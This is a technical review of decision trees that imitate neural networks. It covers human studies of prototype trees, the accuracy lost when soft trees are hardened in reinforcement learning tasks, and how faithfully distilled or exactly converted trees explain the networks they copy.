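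Some prototypes are clear enough to expose faults in the model. One node separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by testing for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. Other prototypes are ambiguous, such as the sixth on the path for a Tree Swallow, where Nauta and colleagues could not tell whether it matched the bird's white chest or a curved branch. They also found that prototypes near the root are sometimes less meaningful, probably because a single patch there has to divide all the species into two groups.

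The network that computes the similarity also remains unexplained. In a depth-8 tree that classifies birds, the prototypes and leaves account for about 116,000 of the 24 million parameters, or 0.5%. The rest are in the convolutional layers, which determine which patches count as similar. Each vector can also depend on a much larger area than the patch shown, because those layers combine information from neighbouring regions.

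### Whether people see the same similarity

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that people and the model may disagree about which patches are alike. Kim and colleagues tested this with a ProtoTree for birds. In pilot studies, the full tree, with 511 nodes and up to ten steps per prediction, overwhelmed participants. The researchers therefore showed 50 people the model's decisions up to the last two levels and let them finish the path to one of four classes by judging whether each remaining prototype was present.

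Participants chose the right class 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They would do about as well if they judged each of the two nodes correctly 58% of the time. Their ratings of how similar the patches were barely correlated with the model's own scores (0.06). When they had to judge whether a prediction was correct, they accepted 66.0% of the correct predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones.

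Participants could follow a decision tree but could not judge the tests in this one. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple tree correctly. In another version of the study, they looked for the first step in the model's path that they disagreed with, but they still told correct predictions from wrong ones with 52.8% accuracy, no better than chance.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design of that study. They argue that people use detailed rating scales inconsistently, that the participants were not known to have expertise in birds, and that the rectangles around the patches included areas the model had not used. In their own experiments, they outlined the region with the strongest response and asked participants to make simple choices. They trained ProtoTree and six other methods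 on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their relatives.

The study's participants found 89.6% of ProtoTree's prototypes interpretable, meaning that the highlighted region showed a relevant part of the animal or car. But they judged a prototype to be similar to the region the model had matched with it only 35.0% of the time. The highest rate among the seven methods was 43.0%. So people can make sense of most prototypes alone, but they often don't see the similarity that the node tests for.

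A low similarity is sometimes right. When a ProtoTree sends an image left because no patch resembles the prototype, even the nearest patch should look different. Davoodi and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by using the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. Kim and colleagues' correlation does not have this problem, because if people judged similarity as the model does, they would give low ratings to exactly those patches with low scores. The two studies used different designs but reached similar results. A reader who sees a red chest in the prototype will assume that the node tests for red chests, and that assumption is often unreliable.

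The explanations barely helped participants recognise wrong predictions, but participants still valued them. Across the four methods that Kim and colleagues tested, people wanted a model without explanations to be, on average, 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. By that standard, many would accept the 5.3 points of accuracy that a single ProtoTree loses on birds.

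### Names for nodes: Neural-Backed Decision Trees

Wan and colleagues label the nodes of their Neural-Backed Decision Trees with words instead of pictures. The trees take their structure from the network's last layer. Each inner node gets the average of that layer's weight vectors for the classes below it, and an image's features determine the probability of each branch. The model predicts the class at the most probable leaf.

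The nodes' names come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. If a node's branches lead to "dog" and "cat", it takes the name of the nearest concept that covers both, "mammal". The name describes the classes below the node and may not describe what the node tests. Wan and colleagues note that WordNet lacks many ideas that a network could use to group objects, such as the cylindrical shape of pencils and wires, or the water around fish and boats.

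Researchers checked the names by running the nodes on images of objects from classes absent from training. A node that separated animals from vehicles put 74.8% of the new images on the correct side, compared with 66.1% for the predictions of an ordinary network. For a node that separated carnivores from hoofed animals, the figures were 67.8% and 51.4%. The names are therefore partly accurate, but the animal-vehicle node still put about one in four new images on the wrong side.

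In the first of three surveys, participants saw three images and had to find the one that the model had misclassified. With saliency maps and class probabilities, they found it in 87 of 600 responses. With the named path and its probabilities, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", they found it in 237. Guessing would give about 200, so the paths helped only a little, and the saliency maps seem to have led people away from the right answer. Wan and colleagues describe 237 as nearly three times better than 87. The participants did not see the last decision on the path, where about 37% of the errors occur, but if they had guessed on those and caught all the others, they would still have found about 450.

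In the second survey, participants classified very blurred images with help from two models that always disagreed, one explained by a named path and the other by a saliency map. Each model was right in 30% of cases. Participants sided with the named path in 52% of responses and with the saliency map in 28%. The third survey asked people which explanation they trusted more when both models gave the same answer. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% chose the path, and the share rose to 73.5% for misclassified images. Wan and colleagues count these results as improved trust. The results show that named paths are persuasive, but people who understood the nodes should have trusted the paths less when the model was wrong.

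These participants saw the branch probabilities of a soft tree, but with names in place of the weighted sums that produced them. Kim and colleagues' participants saw patches, and Silva and colleagues' saw hardened trees. None of the three studies tested whether people can work with a soft node as Frosst and Hinton drew it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a design that would suit such a test. Its 1,000 participants worked out a model's output for one input and then for a slightly changed one, using decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression. Logistic regression takes the sigmoid of a weighted sum, which is the same calculation as a single soft node. Repeating the exercise with a whole path of soft nodes, and comparing the results with those for a hard tree of equal accuracy, would measure how much readability the soft tree loses.

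## What is lost when a soft tree is made hard

People find a hardened tree easier to read than a soft one, but it may make worse decisions. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a program's score is the total reward it collects in one attempt. A single bad action can greatly reduce that total because it changes every situation that follows.

### Soft trees trained on reward

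Silva and colleagues trained soft trees directly on reward, without a teacher, and then reduced each node to a yes-or-no test of one feature. They used four tasks. In CartPole, the program earns one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. In lunar lander, it lands a spacecraft, and a score of 200 counts as solving the task. In the wildfire task, two drones lose points for their distance from two spreading fires. In the last task, a small battle from the game StarCraft II, three units hunt for enemies.

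| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Hardening the trees barely affected performance on CartPole and reduced it slightly on wildfire tracking, but it cut the StarCraft score by about a third and ruined performance on the lunar lander. Silva and colleagues describe the hardened trees as competitive with the best networks, which is not true on the lunar lander. They also hardened rule lists, whose StarCraft score fell further, from 11.3 to 0.7.

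The best soft trees for wildfire tracking and lunar lander both had 32 leaves, but only the lunar lander tree lost much performance when made hard, so tree size doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the tasks need different tests. The fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest, so a drone can do well by checking how far north or west a fire is, one distance at a time. A spacecraft that tilts to the left may need opposite corrections depending on how fast it is already turning, so a test has to weigh angle and turning speed together.

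Marton and colleagues repeated the comparison while testing SYMPOL, their method for training a hard tree from the start. They trained both the soft trees and SYMPOL's hard trees directly from reward, and also distilled trained networks into ordinary hard trees. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hardened soft tree | SYMPOL | Hard tree distilled from the network (depth 8) |
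|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −72 | −77 | −205 | −80 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −124 | −221 | −57 | −150 |
| Mountain car (driving out of a valley) | 95 | −4 | −10 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum (swinging up and balancing) | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −854 |

The hardened soft tree has the lowest score on every task. SYMPOL, which also tests one feature per node as the hardened tree does, scores about as well as the soft tree on CartPole and pendulum. Single-feature tests are therefore good enough for those tasks, and the hardened trees failed because they used the wrong tests.

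Some of the loss occurs before hardening. The soft trees were already far behind the network on lunar lander and mountain car, and clearly behind on pendulum. On mountain car the soft tree had learned almost nothing, so hardening could not make it much worse. Silva and colleagues' soft tree did match their network on lunar lander, but the network they chose for that task had no hidden layers, and its score of 87.7 is well short of the 241 that Marton and colleagues got from a deeper one.

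### How large the loss is

Marton and colleagues summarise the losses with Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results:

$$d = \frac{\text{average reward of the trained model} - \text{average reward of the model in use}}{\text{standard deviation}} .$$

By convention, a $d$ above 0.8 is a large effect. Averaged over the five tasks, $d$ is 3.1 for hardened soft trees. For hard trees distilled from networks, it is 3.4 at depth 5 and 2.5 at depth 8. For SYMPOL, where the trained model and the model in use are the same tree, it is −0.02.

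These figures support the claim that conversion does real damage, but they are a poor guide to how much, and the rewards themselves are more informative. Distilling a network into a hard tree lowered the CartPole score from 500 to 446 at depth 5 and to 476 at depth 8, yet $d$ is 0.6 for the larger drop and 1.2 for the smaller one, because the scores at depth 5 varied more. The network itself, which was never converted, has a $d$ of 1.2 on pendulum, where its reward fell from −169 in validation to −191 in the final test. SYMPOL's average is near zero because a gain on mountain car cancels small losses elsewhere.

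### Why the two studies disagree on CartPole

Silva and colleagues' trees lost half a point on CartPole when hardened, while Marton and colleagues' trees lost 372. The difference is probably due mainly to how they selected their trees. Silva and colleagues tried several tree sizes and hardened the best agents they found, so their result shows how well hardening can turn out. Marton and colleagues trained five trees, hardened each and averaged the results over five attempts per tree, so their result shows what to expect from a typical training run.

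The trees also differed in size. Silva and colleagues report that two leaves, and so a single test, worked best for CartPole, although the hardened tree they draw is somewhat larger. Marton and colleagues used trees of depth 7, with up to 127 tests, and hardening can introduce an error at each one. Hardening the trees and removing redundant branches left only about seven tests per tree on CartPole and one on mountain car. SYMPOL's trees for CartPole started at the same depth and kept about 19 tests.

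Marton and colleagues had replaced the sigmoid and softmax in Silva and colleagues' method with versions that tend to use fewer features per node, which should have made hardening easier. The result also doesn't depend on the training algorithm. With a less stable algorithm, the soft tree still scored 500 on CartPole, but the hardened tree scored only 11.

Results on grid puzzles, which suit single-feature tests, are further evidence that the conversion is at fault. In one puzzle, the program has to find a gap in a wall of lava. Hardening lowered the soft tree's score from 0.84 to 0.26 on the smaller version and from 0.95 to 0.38 on the larger one. SYMPOL scored 0.95 on both.

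Silva and colleagues' most striking claim, that their hardened tree scored seven times as high as an ordinary tree on CartPole, depends on a weak comparison. They fitted the ordinary tree to the recorded actions of their best agent, and it scored 66. Marton and colleagues built ordinary trees in much the same way, and theirs scored 446 and 476.

### Trees that copy a controller

Ding and colleagues trained soft trees to imitate hand-written controllers for CartPole and lunar lander, using 10,000 recorded attempts at each task. They then hardened the trees with Silva and colleagues' procedure. On CartPole, the soft trees chose the controller's action about 94% of the time and scored 500 at every depth tested. After hardening, they matched the controller about 50% of the time, no better than choosing between the two actions at random, and scored about 40. On lunar lander, hardening reduced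 the score of a depth-5 tree from 191 to −94.

A simple rule for CartPole, which Ding and colleagues quote, shows how this can happen. It pushes the cart right when

$$3 \times \text{angle} + \text{angular velocity} > 0 ,$$

and left otherwise. One soft node can represent this rule. Hardening would keep only the angle, which has the larger weight. Suppose the pole leans right by 0.05 but is swinging back to the left at 0.4. The full rule gives 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25 and pushes left, which slows the swing. The hardened rule pushes right because the pole still leans right, and this makes the pole swing left even faster.

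Part of the damage may be avoidable, because Ding and colleagues' formula, like Silva and colleagues', ignores large negative weights. If Ding and colleagues' program follows the formula, a small correction might have prevented some of the drop in score.

Their own design, the cascading decision tree, joins two soft trees. The first tree sorts the input into a leaf, and each leaf holds a few weighted sums of the raw features (two in most of their experiments). The second tree tests those sums and chooses the action. Hardening reduces each test to one feature, but the second tree's features are the weighted sums, which hardening leaves intact. With those sums available, hard tests were enough for the cascading trees to score between 489 and 500 on CartPole, although the hardened trees agreed with the controller only 82% to 89% of the time.

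The lunar lander results were less encouraging. The four cascading designs scored between 107 and 200 before hardening and between −230 and 7 after it. Ding and colleagues also hardened the two trees separately. In the best design, hardening only the second tree lowered the score from 200 to 151, while hardening only the first lowered it to −14. That fits the idea that the loss comes from reducing tests of raw features, but in the other three designs hardening the second tree lowered the score more. The scores also varied by 100 points or more in nearly every case, so these comparisons can't show whether the idea is right.

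Ding and colleagues also measured how much the trees changed from one training run to the next. They matched each node with the most similar node in the other tree and averaged the differences in weights. On CartPole, two ordinary soft trees were 0.21 apart, compared with about 0.90 for a tree with random weights. On lunar lander, the figures were 0.50 and 0.92. Cascading trees were more stable on CartPole, at 0.07 to 0.19, but not on lunar lander, at 0.53 to 0.63. Drawings of hardened trees from four runs also differ visibly. Hardening can magnify small differences. If a node gives two features weights of 0.51 and 0.49 in one run and the reverse in the next, the soft tests are nearly identical, but the hardened trees test different features.

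In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) distilled a trained network that controls a heat pump into a differentiable decision tree. The controller uses the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature to choose one of five power levels. Its reward falls as discomfort and the cost of electricity rise. After training, each node of the tree keeps only the feature with the largest weight.

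Van Puyvelde and colleagues build a tree one test at a time instead of training a full tree all at once. They add each test at the leaf whose output differs most from the network's, and train it only on the examples that reach it, keeping the earlier tests fixed. They compared these uneven trees with full trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests over 14 days of simulated heating. Given enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the network's reward than the full trees did. However, the researchers show the rewards only as box plots and don't compare the trees before and after hardening, so their results can't show how much reward was lost in hardening. Growing the tree this way might reduce that loss if each test were hardened before the next one was trained, since later tests could then correct some of its errors.

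### Keeping the weighted sums

Freezing a soft tree makes its routing hard but keeps every weighted sum, so any loss comes from the hard routing alone. Moayyedi and Yang measured this loss in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, starting with the artificial classification data described earlier. They trained all the models on the true labels, without a teacher.

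| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Hard tree, one feature per test | 57.10% |
| Hard tree, weighted sums | 59.75% |
| Soft tree | 90.35% |
| Soft tree trained with falling temperature, then frozen | 91.80% |
| Neural network | 97.80% |

The hard trees in the first two rows perform poorly, but Moayyedi and Yang limited them to 15 tests, while the soft tree had 63, and built them with older algorithms that choose one split at a time. The frozen tree is also a hard tree, with 63 weighted sums, and is slightly more accurate than the soft tree in the row above. Lowering the temperature during training had reduced the accuracy lost by freezing from 7.25 percentage points to 0.05.

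Moayyedi and Yang then trained a soft tree directly on reward to plan the upkeep of steel bridges. Each year, the tree takes as input the share of a bridge's girders in each of four conditions, from good to severe, and chooses whether to do nothing, maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace them. The aim is to keep the total cost over 200 years low, including the expected cost of a collapse. They again lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01 during training, and they added an L1 penalty on the weights. Afterwards, they froze the tree and removed the tests that had no weights left, along with branches that no bridge could reach.

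A tree that started with about a thousand tests ended with one. If $s_1$ is the share of girders in the best condition and $s_2$ the share in the next best, the rule is to repair when

$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0 ,$$

and to carry out maintenance otherwise. Over 1,000 simulated bridges, the average cost was 1,541 units for the neural network, 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,594 for the single rule. Costs varied so much between bridges that differences of this size could be due to chance. Too strong a penalty did real harm, though. When it was ten times as large, the soft tree's average cost rose to 3,754.

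The result is impressive, but the task needed only a simple rule. Under the final rule, a bridge is repaired when the share of its girders in the best condition falls below a cut-off. This cut-off would be 68% without the weight on $s_2$, and the weight only moves it between 68% and 71%. Reducing this node to one feature would therefore change few decisions, unlike in CartPole, where the angle alone is a bad guide. Engineers can also change a rule they can read. When Moayyedi and Yang added a requirement to rehabilitate any bridge with more than 10% of its girders in the worst condition, the average cost in a new set of simulations was 1,561, compared with 1,591 for the original rule.

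Panda and colleagues give evidence from harder tasks. They trained hard trees that test weighted sums of features directly on reward, so there was no soft tree to convert. These trees tied for the best score on CartPole. On lunar lander, they beat other kinds of trees by at least 28% with only 32 leaves, the same number as in Silva and colleagues' failed tree. VIPER, which distils a network into a hard tree with single-feature tests, needed more than 1,300 leaves for a comparable score. On two tasks with continuous controls, Panda and colleagues' trees scored 2% to 3% higher than neural networks.

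### Fitting a new hard tree

Single-feature tests can also work well if an algorithm chooses them directly instead of deriving them from a soft tree's weights. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained soft trees directly on reward to control robot arms. The tree chooses among 8 or 16 learned skills, such as movements that open a drawer, and a neural network carries out the chosen skill. They write that keeping only the largest weight in each test often makes a tree clearly worse. They instead recorded the soft tree's choices in 1,000 attempts at each task and used CART to fit a hard tree with at most 64 leaves to those records.

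| Task | Subtasks completed by the soft tree | Subtasks completed by the new hard tree |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Kitchen, second set | 2.58 | 2.52 |
| Drawer, slider and lights | 1.90 | 2.42 |
| Office cleaning | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On average, the hard trees did at least as well as the soft trees they copied. When Wen and colleagues trained CART on only the more successful attempts, the scores rose further, to 3.00 on the drawer task, but that gain comes from better examples, not the conversion. The tree's task is also easier here than in lunar lander, because the network handles the fine movements.

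Without such help, a hard tree with single-feature tests may need to be very large. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) distilled neural networks into hard trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The trees nearly matched the networks on CartPole (488 against 500) and pendulum (−207 against −174), but earned only about half as much reward on two simulated walking and running tasks. The pendulum result is far better than the −854 that Marton and colleagues got from distilled trees with at most 256 leaves. Size probably accounts for part of the difference, though Marton and colleagues also trained their trees on only 25 recorded attempts.

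Ringer and Tokic then removed rarely used branches, checking the reward after each step. This cut a tree for lunar lander with continuous controls from 1,024 leaves to 32 and lowered its score from 237 to 206. Some intermediate trees scored lower, including one with 116 leaves that scored 138, so the smallest acceptable tree is hard to predict. For CartPole, six leaves were enough to keep the original performance. Many leaves in a large tree may therefore be unnecessary, but finding out which ones takes many trial runs.

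### Which step does the damage

Hardening a soft tree makes its routing abrupt and reduces each weighted sum to one feature. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) attribute the difference between a soft tree and its hardened version to both changes. The results above suggest that dropping features usually does more harm. Freezing did almost no harm when the temperature fell during training, and hard trees with weighted sums can match networks. Ding and colleagues also found that in soft trees of depth 5 for lunar lander, most routing probabilities along the most likely path were already close to 1. Making the routing abrupt should therefore change little, yet hardened trees of that depth lost 285 points.

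Abrupt routing could still account for some of the loss on CartPole and lunar lander. Marton and colleagues' soft trees for those tasks had a fixed temperature of 1, the setting at which Moayyedi and Yang lost 7 points by freezing. Single-feature tests can also work well, as they did for SYMPOL and for Wen and colleagues. The harm comes from deleting features after training, when the thresholds and the rest of the tree still depend on them.

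A direct test would take the same trained soft trees and run each in four versions.

| | All features | Largest weight only |
|---|---|---|
| Soft routing | Original soft tree | Soft tree with one feature per node |
| Hard routing | Frozen tree | Fully hardened tree |

The drop in performance from the original to the frozen tree would measure how much is lost to abrupt routing, and the drop from the original to the soft tree with one feature per node would measure how much is lost by removing features. If the fully hardened tree lost more than these two drops combined, each change would be making the other's effect worse. All four versions should always choose the most likely action, because soft trees often choose actions at random during training and hardened ones don't. The comparison would need several training runs per task, with both fixed and falling temperatures. It should also record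 how often each version picks the original tree's action in the same situations, because a few wrong actions can end an attempt early in a task like CartPole but hardly matter in others.

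## Whether the tree explains the network it copied

A bank that has trained a network to judge credit applications can replace it with a distilled tree. The tree's tests are then the actual reasons for each rejection, whatever the network would have decided. The bank can also keep the network and use the tree to tell rejected customers why they were turned down. In that case the tree is only a hypothesis about how the network works, and it can give the wrong reasons even if it is accurate and easy to read.

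Frosst and Hinton intended the first use. Their tree mimics the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way", and nothing in their method makes the tree's filters resemble anything inside the network.

### Agreement without a shared mechanism

Suppose that in the bank's records, customers with high incomes always have high balances, and customers with low incomes always have low ones. The network relies on income and the tree tests balance, so they give the same decision on every record. Their decisions differ only when an applicant breaks this pattern, such as someone with large savings and no job. Until then, a bank using the tree to explain rejections tells customers that their balance was too low, although the network rejected them because of their income.

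A tree that matches a network on every possible input may still not explain how the network reaches its decisions. For example, a network might add up three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, and approve anyone with at least two. One tree tests A, then B, and tests C only if the first two answers differ. Another tests C, then A, and tests B only if those answers differ. Both trees match the network on all eight possible inputs. For a customer with all three features, the explanation read from the first tree is A and B, and the one from the second is C and A, but the network gave all three features equal weight.

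A tree explains a network poorly if the two often disagree, and it may do so even if they always agree.

### What accuracy reveals about fidelity

Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, which is how often the tree gives the same answer as the network. Their accuracy figures still limit what the fidelity can be. Let $e_N$ and $e_T$ be the error rates of the network and the tree on the same test images. The two models agree when both are right and disagree when exactly one is right. When both are wrong, they may or may not give the same answer.

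Disagreement $D$ is lowest if the tree repeats every one of the network's mistakes, with the same wrong answers, and adds its own. It is highest if the two never err on the same image. Hence

$$|e_T - e_N| \;\le\; D \;\le\; e_T + e_N .$$

| Tree | Network's error | Tree's error | Lowest possible disagreement | Highest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, distilled | 0.79% | 3.24% | 2.45% | 4.03% |
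| MNIST, trained on labels only | 0.79% | 5.55% | 4.76% | 6.34% |
| Letter, distilled | 4.1% | 19.0% | 14.9% | 23.1% |

On Letter, the tree disagrees with its teacher on at least one letter in seven, which makes it a poor guide to what the teacher does. On MNIST, the disagreement is between 2.45% and 4.03% of the 10,000 test images. At the low end, the tree reproduces all 79 of the network's mistakes, and at the high end it reproduces none of them. A tree can explain why the network misread a digit only if it misreads that digit in the same way, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether this one does.

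The middle row shows that fidelity can be high even when a tree has not copied the network. That tree was trained without the network's outputs, yet it must agree with the network on at least 93.66% of the images because both are usually right. Agreement on the network's errors would be much better evidence of copying than overall agreement.

Fidelity is also easy to measure because it requires no true labels, only new inputs that resemble those the network will receive. If a finished tree agrees with the network on all of 300 randomly chosen inputs of this kind, the true rate of disagreement is below 1% with about 95% confidence, since a tree that disagreed more often would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

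### Measured agreement in control tasks

In 2020, Dahlin and colleagues measured the fidelity of trees that copied a network playing CartPole. In their version, an attempt lasts at most 200 steps, and the network scored the maximum of 200 in each of 100 attempts. They trained soft and hard trees of depths 2 to 9 on 148,452 recorded situations and the actions the network chose in them, balanced so that each of the two actions appeared equally often.

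They then measured the share of situations, over an evenly spaced grid, in which each tree chose the same action as the network. They also started the tree and the network from each of 625 situations and compared the total rewards the two then collected. Finally, they recorded each tree's average reward in ordinary play and its number of parameters.

Among the soft trees, the one of depth 9 chose the network's action most often. The hard trees' agreement hardly changed with depth. For both kinds, the difference in collected reward generally shrank as depth increased to 8. However, the most faithful soft tree did not reach the maximum score in ordinary play. Only the soft trees of depths 2 to 5 and 7 did, within the margin of error. The paper's discussion names depth 6 as the only exception among the more faithful soft trees, which conflicts with these results. All the hard trees except the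 one of depth 3 reached the maximum.

Dahlin and colleagues suggest that fidelity and reward did not correspond because the grid included many situations that a good controller rarely meets. Attempts usually start with the cart near the centre and the pole nearly upright, while the grid extended to the ends of the track. The grid also left out situations that do occur, since it covered speeds only up to 0.05 and a single push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2. A fidelity score depends on the inputs used to compute it, and the natural inputs for explaining a controller are the situations it encounters.

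On mountain car, trees that matched the network's action only about 80% of the time earned about as much reward as the network. Those trees would be adequate replacements for the network, but someone using them to explain it would be wrong about its action roughly one time in five.

In a car-racing game with images as input, the soft trees failed to complete the task. Hard trees of depth 16 or more almost always chose the network's action on held-out frames from a single track, and drove as well as the network. But every attempt on a track started from the same point at zero speed, so the held-out frames probably looked much like the training frames. High agreement on them is therefore weak evidence of what the tree would do elsewhere on the road.

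Coppens and colleagues (2019) had already used Frosst and Hinton's kind of tree to explain a network that plays a Mario game. Dahlin and colleagues cite that study when they argue that a student's score does not show how well it explains its teacher, particularly if the student plays worse than the teacher.

### How small disagreements add up

A controller's action affects the situations it faces next, unlike a digit classifier's output. If a tree departs from the network's behaviour once, it may reach situations that the training data don't cover because the network never visited them, and there it is more likely to go wrong again.

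Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound from 2010 by Ross and Bagnell that shows how bad this can get. Suppose the tree departs from the network in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the network visits, an attempt lasts $T$ steps, and each step can cost at most 1. The chance that the first departure comes at any given step is at most $\epsilon$, and in the worst case every later step is then a loss. Adding up over all the steps gives

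$$\text{cost of the tree} \;\le\; \text{cost of the network} + T^2\epsilon .$$

With 200 steps and 1% disagreement, $T^2\epsilon$ is 400, which exceeds the largest possible loss for an attempt, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, disagreement would have to be below 0.025%, or one situation in 4,000. If disagreements are independent, a tree with 1% disagreement has only a 13% chance of matching the network on all 200 steps. The bound describes the worst case, though. The trees for mountain car disagreed with the network constantly and still did well, so most of their disagreements must have been harmless or easy to correct.

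Li and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch between fidelity and reward in the video game Pong, using hard trees of limited size. One tree scored −7.6 and another matched the network's score of 21.0, although they describe the two trees as equally faithful. They also measured how far the distribution of situations each tree visited was from the network's, with zero meaning identical. The distance was 0.09 for their own tree and 0.34 for one built with VIPER, although the two played about equally well.

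VIPER runs the tree, records the situations it reaches, labels each with the action the network would have taken, and adds these examples to the training data. This is sensible if the tree will replace the network, because the tree then has to handle the consequences of its own mistakes. Li and colleagues object that the network would never reach some of those situations, yet they still shape the tree. A reader trying to understand the network would then study tests in the tree that have no bearing on the network's behaviour. Their alternative uses only the network's own runs and weights each disagreement between tree and network by the reward that would be lost, with an optional penalty for any disagreement, regardless of lost reward.

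### Converting a network exactly

One way to rule out disagreement between the tree and the network is to derive the tree from the network's weights instead of from examples. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, do this for fully connected networks whose hidden units are ReLUs and whose output is the action with the highest score. A ReLU passes on a positive input (it is "on") and otherwise outputs zero (it is "off"). For any given pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to weighted sums of the raw inputs.

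The conversion builds the tree from the root down:

1. If some hidden unit could still be either on or off for the inputs that reach a node, the node tests whether that unit is on. Earlier units come first, so the test is always a weighted sum of the raw inputs.
2. If all the units are settled but more than one action could still win, the node compares the scores of two of those actions.
3. If only one action can win, the node becomes a leaf with that action.

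At each step, the program solves small optimisation problems to check which outcomes are possible, so it never creates a branch that no input can reach.

Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose one hidden unit outputs $\max(x, 0)$ for an input $x$. The scores of the network's three actions are 0.001, 0 and the unit's output. The root of the tree tests whether $x$ is above 0. If not, the tree chooses the first action. If so, a second node tests whether $x$ is above 0.001, and the tree chooses the third action if it is and the first if it isn't. Testing only whether $x$ is above 0.001 would give the same decisions, but the three-leaf tree also shows when the hidden unit switches on, so it preserves part of the network's mechanism.

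Chang and colleagues call their tree a soft decision tree because its nodes use sigmoids, but each input follows only the more likely branch, so it is a hard tree with oblique splits. They prove that the tree chooses the same action as the network for every possible input, which testing could not establish for a distilled tree.

The price is size. For a network with $n$ inputs, $m$ actions and hidden layers of widths $w_1, w_2, \dots$, their proof limits the number of nodes to

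$$2^m \prod_l \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{w_l}{k} .$$

For a CartPole network with four inputs, one hidden layer of eight units and two actions, the limit is 652. For a mountain car network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three actions, it is about 2.2 million. Actual trees can be much smaller. In the example with one hidden unit, the limit is 16 and the tree has five nodes. Chang and colleagues stress that the limit grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but that holds for a fixed number of inputs. For a 784-pixel image and a single hidden layer of 100 units, the sum alone is $2^{100}$.

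The method needs no assumption about what the network has learned, and the proof covers every network of the right form. It is uncertain how large a network the method can handle in practice, since the experiments cover only small controllers for mountain car and CartPole. Chang and colleagues intend the trees for a verification program rather than for human readers. The network stays in control, and the program uses the tree to check whether the controller will reach its goal from every starting point in a given range. The check ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for mountain car, and up to twice as fast for CartPole.

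### A tree on the network's own features

*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) keeps the layers that compute features and uses a tree to imitate only the layers that turn those features into a class. It trains hard trees with TAO. Each node tests a weighted sum, and an L1 penalty removes most of the weights.

| Network | Features available | Features the tree uses | Nodes in the tree | Network's error | Tree's error |
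|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs in 16 classes | 8,192 | 1,366 | 39 | 6.79% | 7.90% |
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 800 | 505 | 27 | 0.61% | 1.67% |

A CART tree on the same VGG16 features needed 1,381 nodes and had an error of 21.2%.

Hada and colleagues infer from the similar error rates that the trees mimic the networks well. By the inequality above, though, the tree for photographs could disagree with its network on between 1.1% and 14.7% of test images. The trees also learned from the true labels rather than the network's outputs, although the two were nearly identical on the training images. Better evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which the tree and the network gave almost the same predictions, and from experiments on the network itself.

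Those experiments rely on the features never being negative and the trees' thresholds being practically zero. If a node sends an image right when its weighted sum is positive, setting every feature with a positive weight to zero sends all images left. Doing this at each node on the path to the "Siberian husky" leaf makes the tree classify every image as a husky. Hada and colleagues then made the same changes to the features inside VGG16, and the network's own final layers also classified nearly every image as a husky. The same method worked for the other 15 classes.

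Many classifiers might pass this test, whatever order they make their decisions in, because the changes erase features that point to other classes and can slightly raise those that favour the target. More selective changes, such as preventing the network from ever answering "husky" while leaving the other classes alone, generally worked, but better for some classes than for others. The network also classified about as well as before when it received only the features that the tree used. Together, the experiments show that the tree found features the network depends on, but not that the network decides between groups of classes in the tree's order.

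Hada and colleagues concede that interpreting a mimic explains only the mimic, and that drawing conclusions about the network from it is risky without such checks. Their smaller tree for the photographs grouped classes by background. It put bald eagles with killer whales and ships, and it put goldfish, which the training images show in bowls, in a group of their own. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network might therefore misclassify an eagle standing on a road, but this still needs to be tested with photographs of eagles on roads.

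### Recovering a tree from the network's representation

In those experiments, the tree took its features from the network but not its sequence of tests. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, looks for the tests inside the network too. The theory assumes the inputs are yes-or-no features and the network has learned a function that some small decision tree computes exactly. Finding that tree from the network's outputs alone is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. The proposed method also uses the hidden units' activations.

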